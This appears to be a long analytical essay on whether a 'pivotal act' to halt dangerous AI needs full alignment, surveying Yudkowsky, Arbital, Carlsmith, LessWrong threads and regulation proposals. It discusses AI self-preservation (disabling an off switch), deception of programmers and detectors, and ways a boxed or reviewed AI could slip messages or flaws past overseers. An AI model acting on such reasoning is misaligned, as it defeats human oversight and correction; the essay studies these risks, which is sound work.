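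One commenter on LessWrong argued that aiming only for a pivotal act could be a mistake. An AI that creates a flourishing civilisation might enjoy the result and so keep that goal as it changed, but a pivotal act would give it nothing to enjoy. This argument works only if an AI's goals depend on what it enjoys, which conflicts with the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Another commenter replied that an AI that cares about people's feelings might try to make them suffer as much as possible if its programmers put a minus sign in the wrong place, and that an AI that only thinks about strawberries can't fail in that way.

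### Choosing the task

If some tasks need less alignment than others, developers should choose a pivotal act that needs less. Arbital's *Minimality principle* says that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan's physical actions look less alarming.

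The amount of alignment a pivotal act needs is often counterintuitive. One commenter on LessWrong imagined an AI that writes such convincing arguments about government that citizens and legislators fix the problem through the proper channels. An AI that can reliably persuade whole countries can probably persuade its operators too, even though its task sounds much gentler than designing new machines. Designing machines might require only what Arbital calls a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands the material world very well but doesn't model human minds, or models them only in very limited ways.

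The same principle applies to the AI's internal workings. Arbital describes it as dangerous for an AI to search every field at once for ways to reach a goal, because it might come up with hacking or manipulation when its operators were expecting chemistry. An AI built for a pivotal act may sometimes have to do this. Its designers could limit it to one field for routine work and make it ask permission before searching more broadly.

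Limits like these are harder to impose than they seem. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, says the aim is to avoid running a dangerous search at all, which is safer than running it and hoping for a harmless answer. But instrumental convergence gives an AI reasons to acquire more power and intelligence for nearly any task, and designers would have to prevent it from doing so in many different places. An AI can also often work out how to do something specific from more general abilities. He illustrates this in *AGI Ruin* by saying that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

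A task can also be less bounded than it sounds. Suppose an AI has put the two strawberries on the plate and is 99% sure it did so correctly. If it wants to make success as likely as possible, it has a reason to check them again, then to build better instruments, and then to stop anyone from entering the room. This work has no natural end unless the AI is satisfied with a good enough result. Arbital lists this "mild optimization" among the unsolved problems of building a task AI.

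The amount of alignment an act needs depends on how long the AI has to work as well as on how difficult the task is. If the AI shuts down once it has finished, it can't correct anything that goes wrong later, so it (or its operators) must have foreseen the consequences extremely well. If it stays on to prevent new projects, it has to remain safe for years, perhaps while other people try to seize it. Disabling chips would require the AI to stay, since somebody could make new ones, but uploading researchers might not, because the uploaded people could carry on the work.

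Another critic would drop the requirement that the first AGI prevent later ones. On this view, developers should build the least dangerous AGI they can align in any meaningful way, and use what they learn to build a stronger one. This would need less alignment than a pivotal act, but it works only if nobody else builds something deadly in the meantime.

### Having alignment and knowing it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he no longer cares how developers align an AI, as long as there is "justifiable cause to believe" that it will not kill everyone. An AI that happened to be safe without that justification would save the world just as well, but nobody would have had a good reason to switch it on.

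In principle, people can have good reason to believe that something is safe without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, but they could see its effects on patients, and if it harmed one patient they could treat the next one differently. The builders of an AI for a pivotal act would have no earlier trials to learn from, so they would probably need to understand a good deal about the AI to be justified in trusting it. This leaves them fewer options than Yudkowsky's willingness to accept any method suggests.

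Carlsmith calls this kind of justified confidence "verification", and calls going ahead without it a "cross-your-fingers" strategy. He distinguishes checking what an AI produces from checking how people made the AI. If an AI claims to have found the two prime factors of a number, anyone can multiply them to check, even if the AI is a hostile superintelligence. Few other claims are so easy to check. Carlsmith thinks people could probably recognise a working cancer cure, especially with help from other AIs, but they would also need some assurance that the AI wasn't faking the data.

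For a pivotal act, most of the confidence in the AI would have to come from knowing how it works. Yudkowsky thinks developers lack this knowledge. He expects a superintelligence to deceive its programmers, so its good behaviour would prove little to them. Training it against a detector of bad thoughts teaches it partly to have fewer such thoughts and partly to have ones that the detector misses.

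The preamble is also unclear about whose probability the 50% is. The reader who asked about parallel universes wanted to know whether it is the estimate of a hypothetical person who knows as much as is practical about what the AI would do, the estimate of the bar's defender, or something else. The difference matters most for the AI's builders. A perfectly informed observer might put the risk at 5% when the builders can't justify any figure below 60%. Only the builders' estimate can guide their decision, so they would need enough alignment to make the AI safe and enough evidence to know that it is.

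### Whether there is a stage in between

Several people on LessWrong have argued that progress in alignment may pass through a stage at which people can safely use a superintelligence for something simple, such as melting GPUs, but not for anything more complicated. This was a reply to the suggestion that an aligned superintelligence wouldn't need to do anything as crude as shutting down laboratories, because it could make the world safe in a kind way that nobody would object to and let AI companies carry on with their work. If there is such a stage, the famous examples of pivotal acts are crude because nobody could yet safely ask for anything better.

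Another commenter expects task AIs to be possible well before anyone understands how to align a general superintelligent agent. Designers would build them using methods that don't depend on that understanding. People could then use the task AIs to enforce a moratorium more reliably, for instance by improving computer security, and could learn from each task AI how to build the next. This is the clearest account of how minimal alignment could lead to full alignment, but the commenter doesn't say what methods the designers would use.

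The person who proposed the kinder act replied that a simple task may be harder to specify than it seems, because the designers would have to define a GPU, an AI laboratory and the shutdown of a laboratory. Those definitions could be more complicated than the one serious attempt this person knew of to specify a full goal. For example, the designers would have to account for GPUs in games consoles and hospital scanners, and for AI chips that aren't GPUs. A full goal can be fairly short if it refers to what people would want after reflection instead of listing the results.

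The objection is strongest against designs that define the goal in mathematics. Operators could also ask, for example, for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, and tell the AI to interpret the request as they meant it. Both goals would then depend on how well the AI understands people. Mistakes would also tend to do less damage in a bounded task. If an AI misjudges what counts as a GPU, it might ruin some games consoles. A Sovereign might ruin the whole future by misjudging what people would want.

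Specifying the goal is only part of the work, and most of the difficulties in *AGI Ruin* apply to a task AI as much as to a Sovereign. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI very hard on one goal doesn't make it want that goal. His example is that natural selection shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, yet people invented contraception. He also says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than its own inputs. An AI that learns from a camera may come to want an image of two strawberries, which it could get by seizing the camera. The designers would have to solve this problem before they could trust the AI even to put two strawberries on a plate.

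The discussion under Arbital's article on task AI is mainly about how much of the difficulty is common to building a task AI and building a Sovereign. A defender of task AI thought it more than 50% likely that a Sovereign would be a lot harder to build, but also took seriously the possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify and to keep doing it as it changes. In that case, a Sovereign might be only 1% harder.

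Their opponent had another reason to doubt that a task AI was much easier. If a task AI is safe because it consults its operators, most of the consultations could be replaced with predictions of what the operators would say. The new AI could cause a catastrophe only if it predicted wrongly or if the original would have caused one too. The wrong predictions would mostly be harmless, because an AI doesn't need to understand all of human morality to predict that its operators won't order it to kill them. Real consultation would also become impractical as AIs made more of the decisions, so a task AI that relied on it would be at a great disadvantage.

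The defender answered that this assumes the main problem has been solved. If an AI could do useful, pivotal things and would never kill anyone except through a wrong prediction, its designers would already have solved alignment in principle. An AI that searches for plans its operators would approve might find one they would approve by mistake, and its prediction of their approval would be correct. This is a good answer to the claim that only predictions matter, but it doesn't show how large the gap is between a task AI and a Sovereign.

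The importance of the gap is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the shared problems take ten years of work, making a task AI safe takes another two, and teaching a Sovereign human values would take another twenty. A pivotal act is then both possible and useful if

*12 years < time available < 30 years.*

The answer to the charge of circularity works if developers have between twelve and thirty years. With less time, they couldn't perform the act safely, and with more, they wouldn't need it to gain time for full alignment. But if a Sovereign is only 1% harder than a task AI, the upper limit falls to about twelve years and six weeks, and a developer would need remarkable luck to fall within the range. If the task AI is harder, the charge is correct, because anyone who could perform the act could have reached full alignment sooner.

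The figures are invented, so they can't show how large the gap is. Yudkowsky's arguments are compatible with a large gap, but the difficulties he lists for both goals are a reason to expect even the easier one to be very hard. One defender of the 50% bar says anyone who could meet it with an AI capable of a pivotal act would probably have solved most of the alignment problem.

That could be true even if the strawberry task is vastly easier than CEV. Most of the *known* obstacles might come before the first safe and powerful AI, while CEV might take many more years of philosophy, psychology and experience with working AGIs. If a safe AI were already running and nobody else could build a dangerous one, people could do that work without the danger that makes the earlier part so hard.

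### Why a powerful AI might refuse to stop

The main reason to doubt that minimal alignment is much easier is the difficulty of corrigibility. In item 23 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that reasons about how to reach its goals won't naturally let people shut it down, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown but wouldn't try to cause it.

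A small example shows why this is difficult. An AI values fetching coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch.

The designers could try to offset the AI's loss from being shut down by giving shutdown a value of its own, *c*. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.9 + 0.1*c*, disabling it is still worth 1, and pressing it immediately is worth *c*. If *c* is less than 1, the AI does best by disabling the switch. If *c* is more than 1, it does best by pressing the switch itself without fetching the coffee.

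If *c* is exactly 1, the AI is indifferent to being shut down. But then it has no reason to repair a broken switch, or to warn its operators about something that would make them press it. The designers would also have to keep adjusting *c* to match what the AI expected to achieve by carrying on, which changes with every situation. So one obvious solution doesn't work, though a better one might.

Yudkowsky expects training to fail for a related reason. He imagines a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic from extensive practice, and whose designers now want it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. They can perhaps train it to give this answer in familiar cases, but it is likely to apply the general rules to new problems. Similarly, an AI that has learned to remove obstacles to its goals would have to keep making an exception for its operators, even in situations unlike any in its training.

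Carlsmith treats resisting shutdown as one kind of power-seeking. Whether an AI attempts it depends on how much it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, and what inhibitions it has. If its makers can influence its values directly, they may be able to make it dislike undermining human control, just as they make it like fetching coffee. It might then leave its off switch alone even if disabling it would be easy. This is a good reply to the example in which the AI cares only about coffee, but not yet a full reply to the arithmetic comparison, because Yudkowsky doubts that such a dislike would survive once the AI became much more capable.

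Carlsmith also thinks item 24 leaves out a possibility. People don't all want exactly the same things, and they resist anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them, yet most don't try to take over the world. A superintelligence could be similar, more like an employee or a citizen than a servant. It might refuse to let people change its values and still respect their lives and laws. Carlsmith admits that taking over would be a very reliable way for a powerful enough superintelligence to protect itself, but it might have such strong inhibitions about killing people, or about being in charge, that it never did so.

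That might be enough alignment for a world in which many people and AIs live together, but it may be the wrong kind for a pivotal act. An AI with strong inhibitions about seizing power could refuse to disable everyone else's chips, because doing so looks a lot like seizing power. Carlsmith argues more generally that designers can't give an AI an aversion to every form of power-seeking, because some tasks require a little of it. Stopping all other developers would require far more. The designers would have to make the AI willing to overpower the rest of the world when told to, but for no other reason. Designing a machine to upload researchers would conflict much less with such inhibitions, which is another reason to choose the act carefully.

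### What current models show

The evidence since Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* is more encouraging about human values than about the rest. Researchers used to wonder how to teach values to an AI that learned only by trial and error, like the programs that mastered Go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December because he thought current methods would be enough, told *Transformer* that current models get a fairly innate understanding of human values from human writing.

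If he is right, the gap between minimal and full alignment has probably shrunk, because part of the extra work for a Sovereign was explaining what people value. A smaller gap weakens the original reason for aiming at a task AI. But an AI can understand values without acting on them, so developers of either a task AI or a Sovereign still have to make it want what they intend.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happen to lead to good behaviour during training. One possible reply is that AIs that learn from human writing have human-like concepts available when they form their goals, something natural selection never gave people. Carlsmith's own plan is to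 control both what AIs want and what they can do, so that people can use the AIs' work even if the AIs' motives are imperfect.

So far, researchers have tested these hopes only on models that couldn't perform a pivotal act. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AIs under control. He says existing methods for overseeing AIs have worked better than he expected, but he expects many of them to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Amodei thinks problems are particularly likely when AIs become more powerful than people, because they then have many more ways to hide what they do. An AI that could perform a pivotal act would almost certainly be more powerful than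 people.

Garriga-Alonso is optimistic partly because he thinks no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. New models cost a great deal and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth. Developers would therefore have many chances to fail and learn. But if no new model can overpower everyone, no developer can use one to stop all the others. The conditions that would make minimal alignment easier to reach would also make it less useful for a pivotal act by a single developer, although several developers or governments acting together might still manage one.

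Yudkowsky no longer recommends attempting technical alignment at humanity's current level of intelligence. According to a footnote that a reader quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Soares would rather enhance people first, for example by uploading them, and let these smarter people work out alignment. They believe even the easier kind of alignment is too hard for the people who would have to do it now.

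## Whether an AI too weak to be dangerous could do it

If a passively safe AI, meaning one too weak to do great damage, could perform a pivotal act, nobody would have to align an AI for that purpose. Yudkowsky calls such an act a "pivotal weak act" and says in *AGI Ruin* that none exist. If he is wrong, the difficulty of minimal alignment hardly matters, because developers could use a weak AI to stop the race and then take as long as they liked over alignment.

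### Why Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists

Yudkowsky says that common proposals to use AI only for some safe-sounding purpose almost always fail. Sometimes the purpose requires a dangerously powerful AI, but more often achieving it wouldn't stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. A sponge is very safe, he says, but building one wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. A less absurd example is an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thinks this would be cool, but Facebook AI Research would continue its work regardless. If somebody did manage to stop Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

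Yudkowsky also gives a general argument that nothing better will turn up. If people could stop every other developer without AI, they could do it now. They can't, he says, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as anyone who would try. So the act has to rely on an AI that works out something people couldn't. But then people don't know enough to predict everything that will happen if they follow its plan. If they could fully understand the plan's effects beforehand, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

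He compares this to showing somebody from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with correct drawings, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

Developers could not avoid the problem by training the AI in safe conditions until it was good at the task. This works for Go because a program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. But a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much, and nobody would get a thousand attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice the first one. The AI would therefore have to succeed at something very unlike its training, and its developers would be relying on its good behaviour to carry over as far as its abilities.

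They might also hope to give the AI only the abilities the act requires. Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars is meant to rule this out. He expects an AI that can do something as difficult as a pivotal act to be capable of much else, including killing everyone. Its safety would then depend on how well its designers had built it, as with the nuclear core.

### What "people can't do it" means

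The argument is weaker than it looks, because people may be unable to do something for several reasons. They may not know how, or they may know how but lack the time or money, or be unable to agree. An AI has to think of something beyond them only if they don't know how.

An AI could make some pivotal acts possible just by providing a lot of cheap labour. For example, a company may know exactly how to check software for security flaws, but need ten thousand engineers to check everything it uses. An AI that did this work in a week wouldn't have to come up with anything an engineer couldn't follow, and engineers could check samples of its work.

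Yudkowsky partly answers this by arguing that if everyone can get cheap labour from AI, other developers can use it to build AGI faster. This is fairly convincing when one company is trying to stop another. It is less so when a government is trying to stop a company, because a government has police and courts, which a company can't get from better software. Governments might also be able to stop the race today but not want to, in which case the obstacle is political.

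An AI might also find a plan that people could check but couldn't have found themselves, or it might be far better than people in one field and harmless outside it. Yudkowsky rejects both ideas, and most of his critics defend one or the other.

### An AI that only proves theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about making a powerful AI safe by restricting what it can tell people. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob says its safety will depend on how well she can give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else.

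Alice suggests putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. When Bob worries that it could manipulate the radio waves, she runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. She won't tell it about humans either, though Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She then limits each answer to a few bits and controls how long the AI takes to reply, so that it can't hide a message in the timing.

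Alice would use those few bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to save the world from dangerous AI. But a hostile AI could name the policy more likely to lead to another hostile AI, and Alice wouldn't be able to tell.

In her final design, the AI has no such choice. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. The AI looks for a proof, and a simple program outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker. Even a hostile superintelligence couldn't get a false theorem past a checker that worked properly. Bob agrees that this might be safe. The design doesn't depend on the AI being weak, because it allows for one that is enormously powerful and completely unaligned.

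Yudkowsky uses this locked-up device to explain why "pivotal act" is a guarded term, and Bob makes the same objection, that no known theorem would save the world. Bob estimates that if MIRI had always had the device, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Most of MIRI's work is thinking up theorems, and it rarely knows exactly which theorem it wants without also knowing whether that theorem can be proved. Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems, but Bob replies that a hostile AI could then hide a trap in a framework it suggests for building AIs.

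Bob also weighs the safety a restriction adds against the usefulness it removes. An oracle only 0.01% safer than an AI that acts in the world wouldn't be worth building, because it would be much less likely to help anyone prevent a catastrophe. According to Arbital, people usually overestimate how much safety a restriction provides, and by the time they have added enough restrictions, the AI often has no obvious use.

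*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, proposes using interactive proofs to get more from a boxed AI without giving it more choice. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

Suppose a colour-blind woman wants to know whether two balls are different colours. She holds them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them to a friend and asks whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, the friend has to guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty right answers would therefore make her almost certain that the colours differ, even if her friend is a liar. Computer scientists have proved that a checker can use this kind of questioning to settle many problems that would take far too long to solve directly.

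The operators could then get a whole design from the boxed AI through yes-or-no questions. They would ask whether any design that meets their specification is shorter than a given length, then whether one of the shortest begins with a 0, and so on for each bit. A design a million bits long would take roughly a million questions. If they always asked for the alphabetically first of the shortest designs, there would be only one right answer, so the AI couldn't substitute a design it preferred.

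According to the post, proofs and software are clearly possible this way but probably wouldn't be pivotal. Designs for nanotechnology would be pivotal, but the operators would have to specify mathematically what they wanted, and nobody knows whether they could.

The AI could also refuse to answer. Its operators couldn't always tell whether it was unable to solve a problem or unwilling to, so it could use silence to steer them towards a plan it liked. Twenty questions allow more than a million patterns of answers and silences, which gives a hostile AI back much of the choice that the box was meant to take away. The operators could commit in advance to what they would ask after each response, but they would need a strategy that led to a pivotal act. According to the post, this problem may be fatal to the proposal.

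azsantosk's *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022) proposes to turn mathematics into money. A mathematical AI would earn its owners $100 billion or more, which would pay for an international organisation to monitor dangerous AGI research, persuade the researchers to stop and help enforce an international ban. azsantosk calls an earlier version of this a stupid plan, in the hope that other people will improve it.

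A commenter objected that these are two plans, one to make money and one to save the world with it. azsantosk agreed, and added that somebody extremely rich could pay for the second without waiting for a mathematical AI. This seems right, and it means that the AI isn't essential to the act. If the organisation would work, people should set it up now with money from another source, because $100 billion from theorems would be no more useful than $100 billion from anything else.

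As of 2026, AIs can prove some theorems that mathematicians hadn't managed to prove, and some of the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People can therefore rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, much as Alice wanted. They still have to read the theorem's statement carefully, because Lean doesn't check that it means what they think it means. Companies are still competing to build more powerful AIs, so Bob's point still holds.

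AIs are also better at some parts of mathematics than others. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt asks whether AI speeds up research if it helps people find a lemma in a paper but not come up with good ideas. Bob similarly complains that most of MIRI's work is thinking up theorems. An AI that supplied good ideas would be much more useful to MIRI, but people would have to judge those ideas, which the proof checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

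### An AI that is superhuman in only one field

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated Yudkowsky on Discord about whether an AI could be brilliant at science and still be safe. Ngo thought an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Humans evolved in places where they had to keep acting to survive, he said, whereas developers can train an AI on mathematics problems. If they train it only on experiments that last a few hours or days, it may never learn to follow a plan for a month.

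Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. Natural selection rewarded humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the ways of thinking that helped with those tasks also turned out to work for proving theorems and flying to the Moon. He calls these ways of thinking deep problem-solving patterns, and he expects an AI that is good enough at difficult science to learn similar ones, which would also be useful for manipulating people. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, didn't reassure him, because he thought it had mostly memorised shallow patterns.

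Ngo answered that people can also make the opposite mistake, because they tend to lump different abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear. Neither had a way to measure which mistake was larger.

Yudkowsky conceded more in this conversation than *AGI Ruin* might suggest. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He said a plausible way to save the world would then be to build a shallow AI that had memorised huge numbers of patterns from proofs. He considered science more dangerous than mathematics, because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and often plans experiments. He thought an AI that only studied data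 from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer than an ordinary scientist. He said that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock", but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that kind of AI.

Ngo also suggested an AI that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety, because a dangerous plan has the same effects whether the AI or a person carries it out. He thought an AI that planned only for hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but it would become very dangerous as soon as somebody gave it a real one. In his view, the danger comes from a powerful search for effective plans, which can include plans that work only because they deceive the people who read them. Ngo then asked whether developers could train the AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating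 people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

The best example in favor of an AI with narrow abilities is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well without knowing anything about human psychology. Ngo asked what makes designing nanotechnology so different. Yudkowsky didn't believe the two problems were of the same kind, but said that if they were, people might be able to design nanotechnology safely with AlphaFold 3. He considered an AI that could design nanotechnology without ever learning to think about humans one of the more plausible miracles, though he didn't expect it to happen.

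Developments since then mostly support Yudkowsky's view that AIs gain different abilities together. The best AIs for mathematics are general-purpose models that can also write software and find ways to break into it. This suggests that a group trying to build a narrow AI would have to depart from the methods that currently produce the strongest systems. It doesn't show that nobody could build one, since companies make general-purpose models partly because customers want them.

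Even if somebody built a narrow AI that could design nanotechnology, people would have to work out the rest of the pivotal act. The AI wouldn't understand other developers or how governments might respond. One critic on LessWrong expects the remaining details to be horribly complicated. Giving the AI an understanding of people and politics would solve this, but it would no longer be narrow.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

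The most important reply to Yudkowsky is that people can often check a solution they couldn't have found, as in Carlsmith's example of prime factors. One critic of *AGI Ruin* says the same is true of research in almost every field, so people could use an AI's ideas without being as clever as the AI.

Yudkowsky's own example, the ReLU, supports the critic. It took decades to find, but anyone told about it can understand it in a minute. There may be equally simple ideas about alignment, or about preventing dangerous AI, that nobody has had yet. So people may be able to understand an idea they couldn't come up with.

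However, researchers didn't have to trust whoever suggested the ReLU, because they could put it into a network and see whether the network worked better. If it didn't, they had lost only an afternoon. A failed pivotal act could kill everyone, so people have to check the plan before they carry it out.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth suggests that most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, comes down to this question. He guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. A commenter objected that this misrepresents Christiano, who thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. If the commenter is right, the two may disagree more about whether the most important work is hard to check than about whether checking can be hard.

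Computer code is a good intermediate case. Reviewers catch many mistakes, and if they can't follow some code, they can reject it or ask for an explanation. But some programmers find it easier to write code themselves than to check somebody else's, and the worst mistakes are the ones that look fine to the reviewer. Companies can tolerate this because they can usually fix a faulty program after releasing it.

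How well review works also depends heavily on whether the plan's author is trying to deceive the reviewers. Suppose that one plan in a hundred contains a fatal flaw and that reviewers miss one fatal flaw in a hundred. If the flaws are honest mistakes, reviewers will approve a fatal plan about once in 10,000 reviews. But a hostile AI that knows its reviewers well can keep searching until it finds a flaw they will miss. The reviewers could then infer very little about their safety from how often they catch honest mistakes.

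A proof is easy to check even if a hostile AI wrote it, because all that matters is whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. When people carry out a plan in the world, all of its effects matter. Engineers might prove that a molecular machine does what its specification says, but the proof wouldn't cover anything the specification left out. They might want to add a condition that the machine must not harm anyone, but they don't know how to state that mathematically.

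Yudkowsky probably asks for too much when he says that people would have to work out all the results of a plan. Nobody knows all the effects of a new bridge or medicine either. People would only need to be confident that a plan wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and for some plans that may be possible. For instance, an AI might suggest a better way to detect secret data centres, and engineers could test the detector on data centres they already knew about. Getting the same confidence about a plan to release self-replicating machines seems much harder.

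Item 30 is too strong as a general claim about what people can check, but it is fairly convincing about the acts Yudkowsky usually has in mind. For people to be able to check a pivotal act, they would have to be able to understand or test each step, and no untested step could be catastrophic if it went wrong. Nobody has proposed such an act and shown that it would work.

### Stopping AI with less than a superintelligence

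In *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?*, Michael Soareverix challenges the assumption that a pivotal act requires a superhuman AGI. He thinks a much less advanced tool that couldn't do anything worse might be enough to stop AI development. He argues that such an act could be humanity's most important safeguard if alignment turns out to be impossible, and he is surprised that people in AI safety discuss it so little. Yudkowsky, however, says people have looked for pivotal weak acts and not found any.

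Soareverix may be right that destroying things takes less intelligence than aligning a superintelligence, but destruction alone would only cause a delay, as with burning GPUs. Governments would treat the act as an attack and go after whoever was responsible. A tool too simple to be dangerous in other ways would be unlikely to hold out against them until somebody solved alignment. The delay would also do terrible harm to everyone who depended on the machines.

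A more promising idea from LessWrong is to have an AI look for flaws in plans to make AI safe. It could design experiments that show how alignment fails, or prove that a popular method can't work, until developers were frightened enough to stop. Ngo had mentioned a similar idea to Yudkowsky, of using arguments or demonstrations to alarm the world's most important decision-makers into holding back AI progress.

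Mistakes do much less harm when people ask an AI to find flaws in designs than when they ask it for a safe design. If half of the flaws it reports aren't real, people waste some time but still learn about the other half. If it wrongly says that a design is safe, everyone may die. Confirming that a design fails in a particular way is also usually easier than showing that it can't fail, and other researchers can repeat an experiment without trusting the AI that suggested it.

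A hostile AI could still hide the most important flaws, or report only those that would push developers towards a design it preferred. Developers who learned about a flaw might also fix only that one and carry on. But the AI's experiments could be convincing even if it were neither aligned nor powerful enough to overpower anyone, so using it to find flaws is the best candidate so far for a pivotal weak act.

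Whether it would be pivotal would depend on how people reacted. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that even governments that had seen an AI nearly take over the world would probably try to build their own, because they would expect others to do so or think they could do a better job. If that is right, better evidence won't be enough unless governments also have some way to stop each other.

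## Preventing superintelligence without an aligned AI

Governments might be able to use laws, inspectors and sanctions to stop companies from building more powerful AI. If so, nobody would need an AI to do it, aligned or not, and it would matter much less how much alignment a pivotal act requires. MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of alignment for about two decades, but it now has more hope for government action.

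### Barten's case for regulation

Otto Barten argued in 2023 that people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation rather than alignment. He accepted Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a pivotal act, but as far as he could see, no leading laboratory, government or policy institute was planning one. They talked instead about keeping powerful AI away from anyone who would misuse it or run it carelessly. Barten called this regulation, by which he meant anything that can limit anyone's access to advanced AI for any length of time.

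Suppose a laboratory aligns a superintelligence but doesn't use it to stop anyone. Governments still have to keep everyone else from building an unaligned one, so they need nearly the same rules as they would without it, with exemptions for a handful of safe laboratories. If they can enforce those rules on almost everyone, Barten says, they can also enforce them on the exempt laboratories. And if they can keep doing so, they have prevented extinction without anybody solving alignment. An aligned superintelligence might still be worth having for medicine or economic growth, but he would leave industry to do that work and prove that the results are safe.

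Banning everyone from building superintelligence is harder than banning almost everyone, because a government may be happy to restrict foreigners and start-ups but not its own leading company, whose AI it wants for its army and its economy. In other ways a complete ban is easier, since inspectors don't have to judge which laboratories are safe, and other countries have less reason to suspect that the rules exist to protect somebody's lead.

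A reader objected that an aligned AGI would make the world safer because it could help detect and stop dangerous ones. Barten replied that stopping people from building AI would usually be against their will, and that only a state could do it legally. An aligned AI might help the state enforce its rules, but he thought it more urgent to get the rules in place.

Barten bets only that regulation is more likely to work than the alternative, in which somebody aligns a superintelligence in time and then uses it for a successful pivotal act. This comparison is reasonable, although a lasting halt also needs several things to go right. Governments have to agree to it, catch whoever cheats, and keep enforcing the halt for as long as necessary.

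### A political problem or a technical one

One critic on LessWrong says that the idea of a pivotal act tries to turn a political problem into a technical one. People can restrict AI by agreement, with a majority enforcing the rules on a minority, or a minority can impose the restriction by force. In this critic's view, "pivotal act" is a euphemism for the second option, and the machine that performs it is a weapon even if it never kills anyone. If developers adopted the idea, the race would get worse, because each would expect to have only one chance and wouldn't trust the others to stop after a single act. If the whole world agreed to the act, it would just be regulation.

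A defender of pivotal acts answered that if most developers accepted the idea, they might cooperate against the few who still wanted to race. The critic doubted this because developers already race partly out of fear that someone else would finish first and do it badly. The defender also pointed out that rules strict enough to stop people from training an AI across thousands of home computers would be fairly authoritarian too. The critic agreed and said all the options were bad.

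The criticism is fair when a company acts alone, but Arbital's definition sets no condition on who acts. The commenter who expects people to build useful task AIs before they understand superintelligence therefore counts a conventional moratorium that actually helps as a pivotal act too. Nothing physical prevents a moratorium from lasting as long as needed, since "GPUs don't grow on trees", but the commenter worries that governments would fail to maintain it without the help of task AIs.

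Another participant in that discussion found it hard to imagine the American government agreeing internally to use such powerful tools, let alone agreeing with the European Union. Nearly everyone with any influence over AI would be taken by surprise, and the resulting distrust and conflict could make extinction more likely.

If a moratorium counts as a pivotal act, the charge of circularity no longer applies, because diplomats and inspectors don't have to align an AI first. But Yudkowsky can reply as he does to proposals for weak pivotal acts, that if people could do this, they could do it now.

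### The gain-of-function challenge

Yudkowsky put this most bluntly in a 2022 reply to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who wants many institutions to reach the same result without one decisive act. Critch had suggested that humanity develop the means to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI had escaped onto the internet. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to do it, or even just to get gain-of-function research banned, which "should be vastly simpler". Until then, he considered the proposal a fairy tale about a brighter world than this one.

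In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or another microbe, sometimes making it more contagious or deadly, to study what it might become. The research earns little money, and few voters would object to a ban. When Yudkowsky wrote, people had also just seen how much harm a new virus can do in a pandemic. If governments still wouldn't ban this research, they seem unlikely to ban a technology on which the world's largest companies are spending huge sums.

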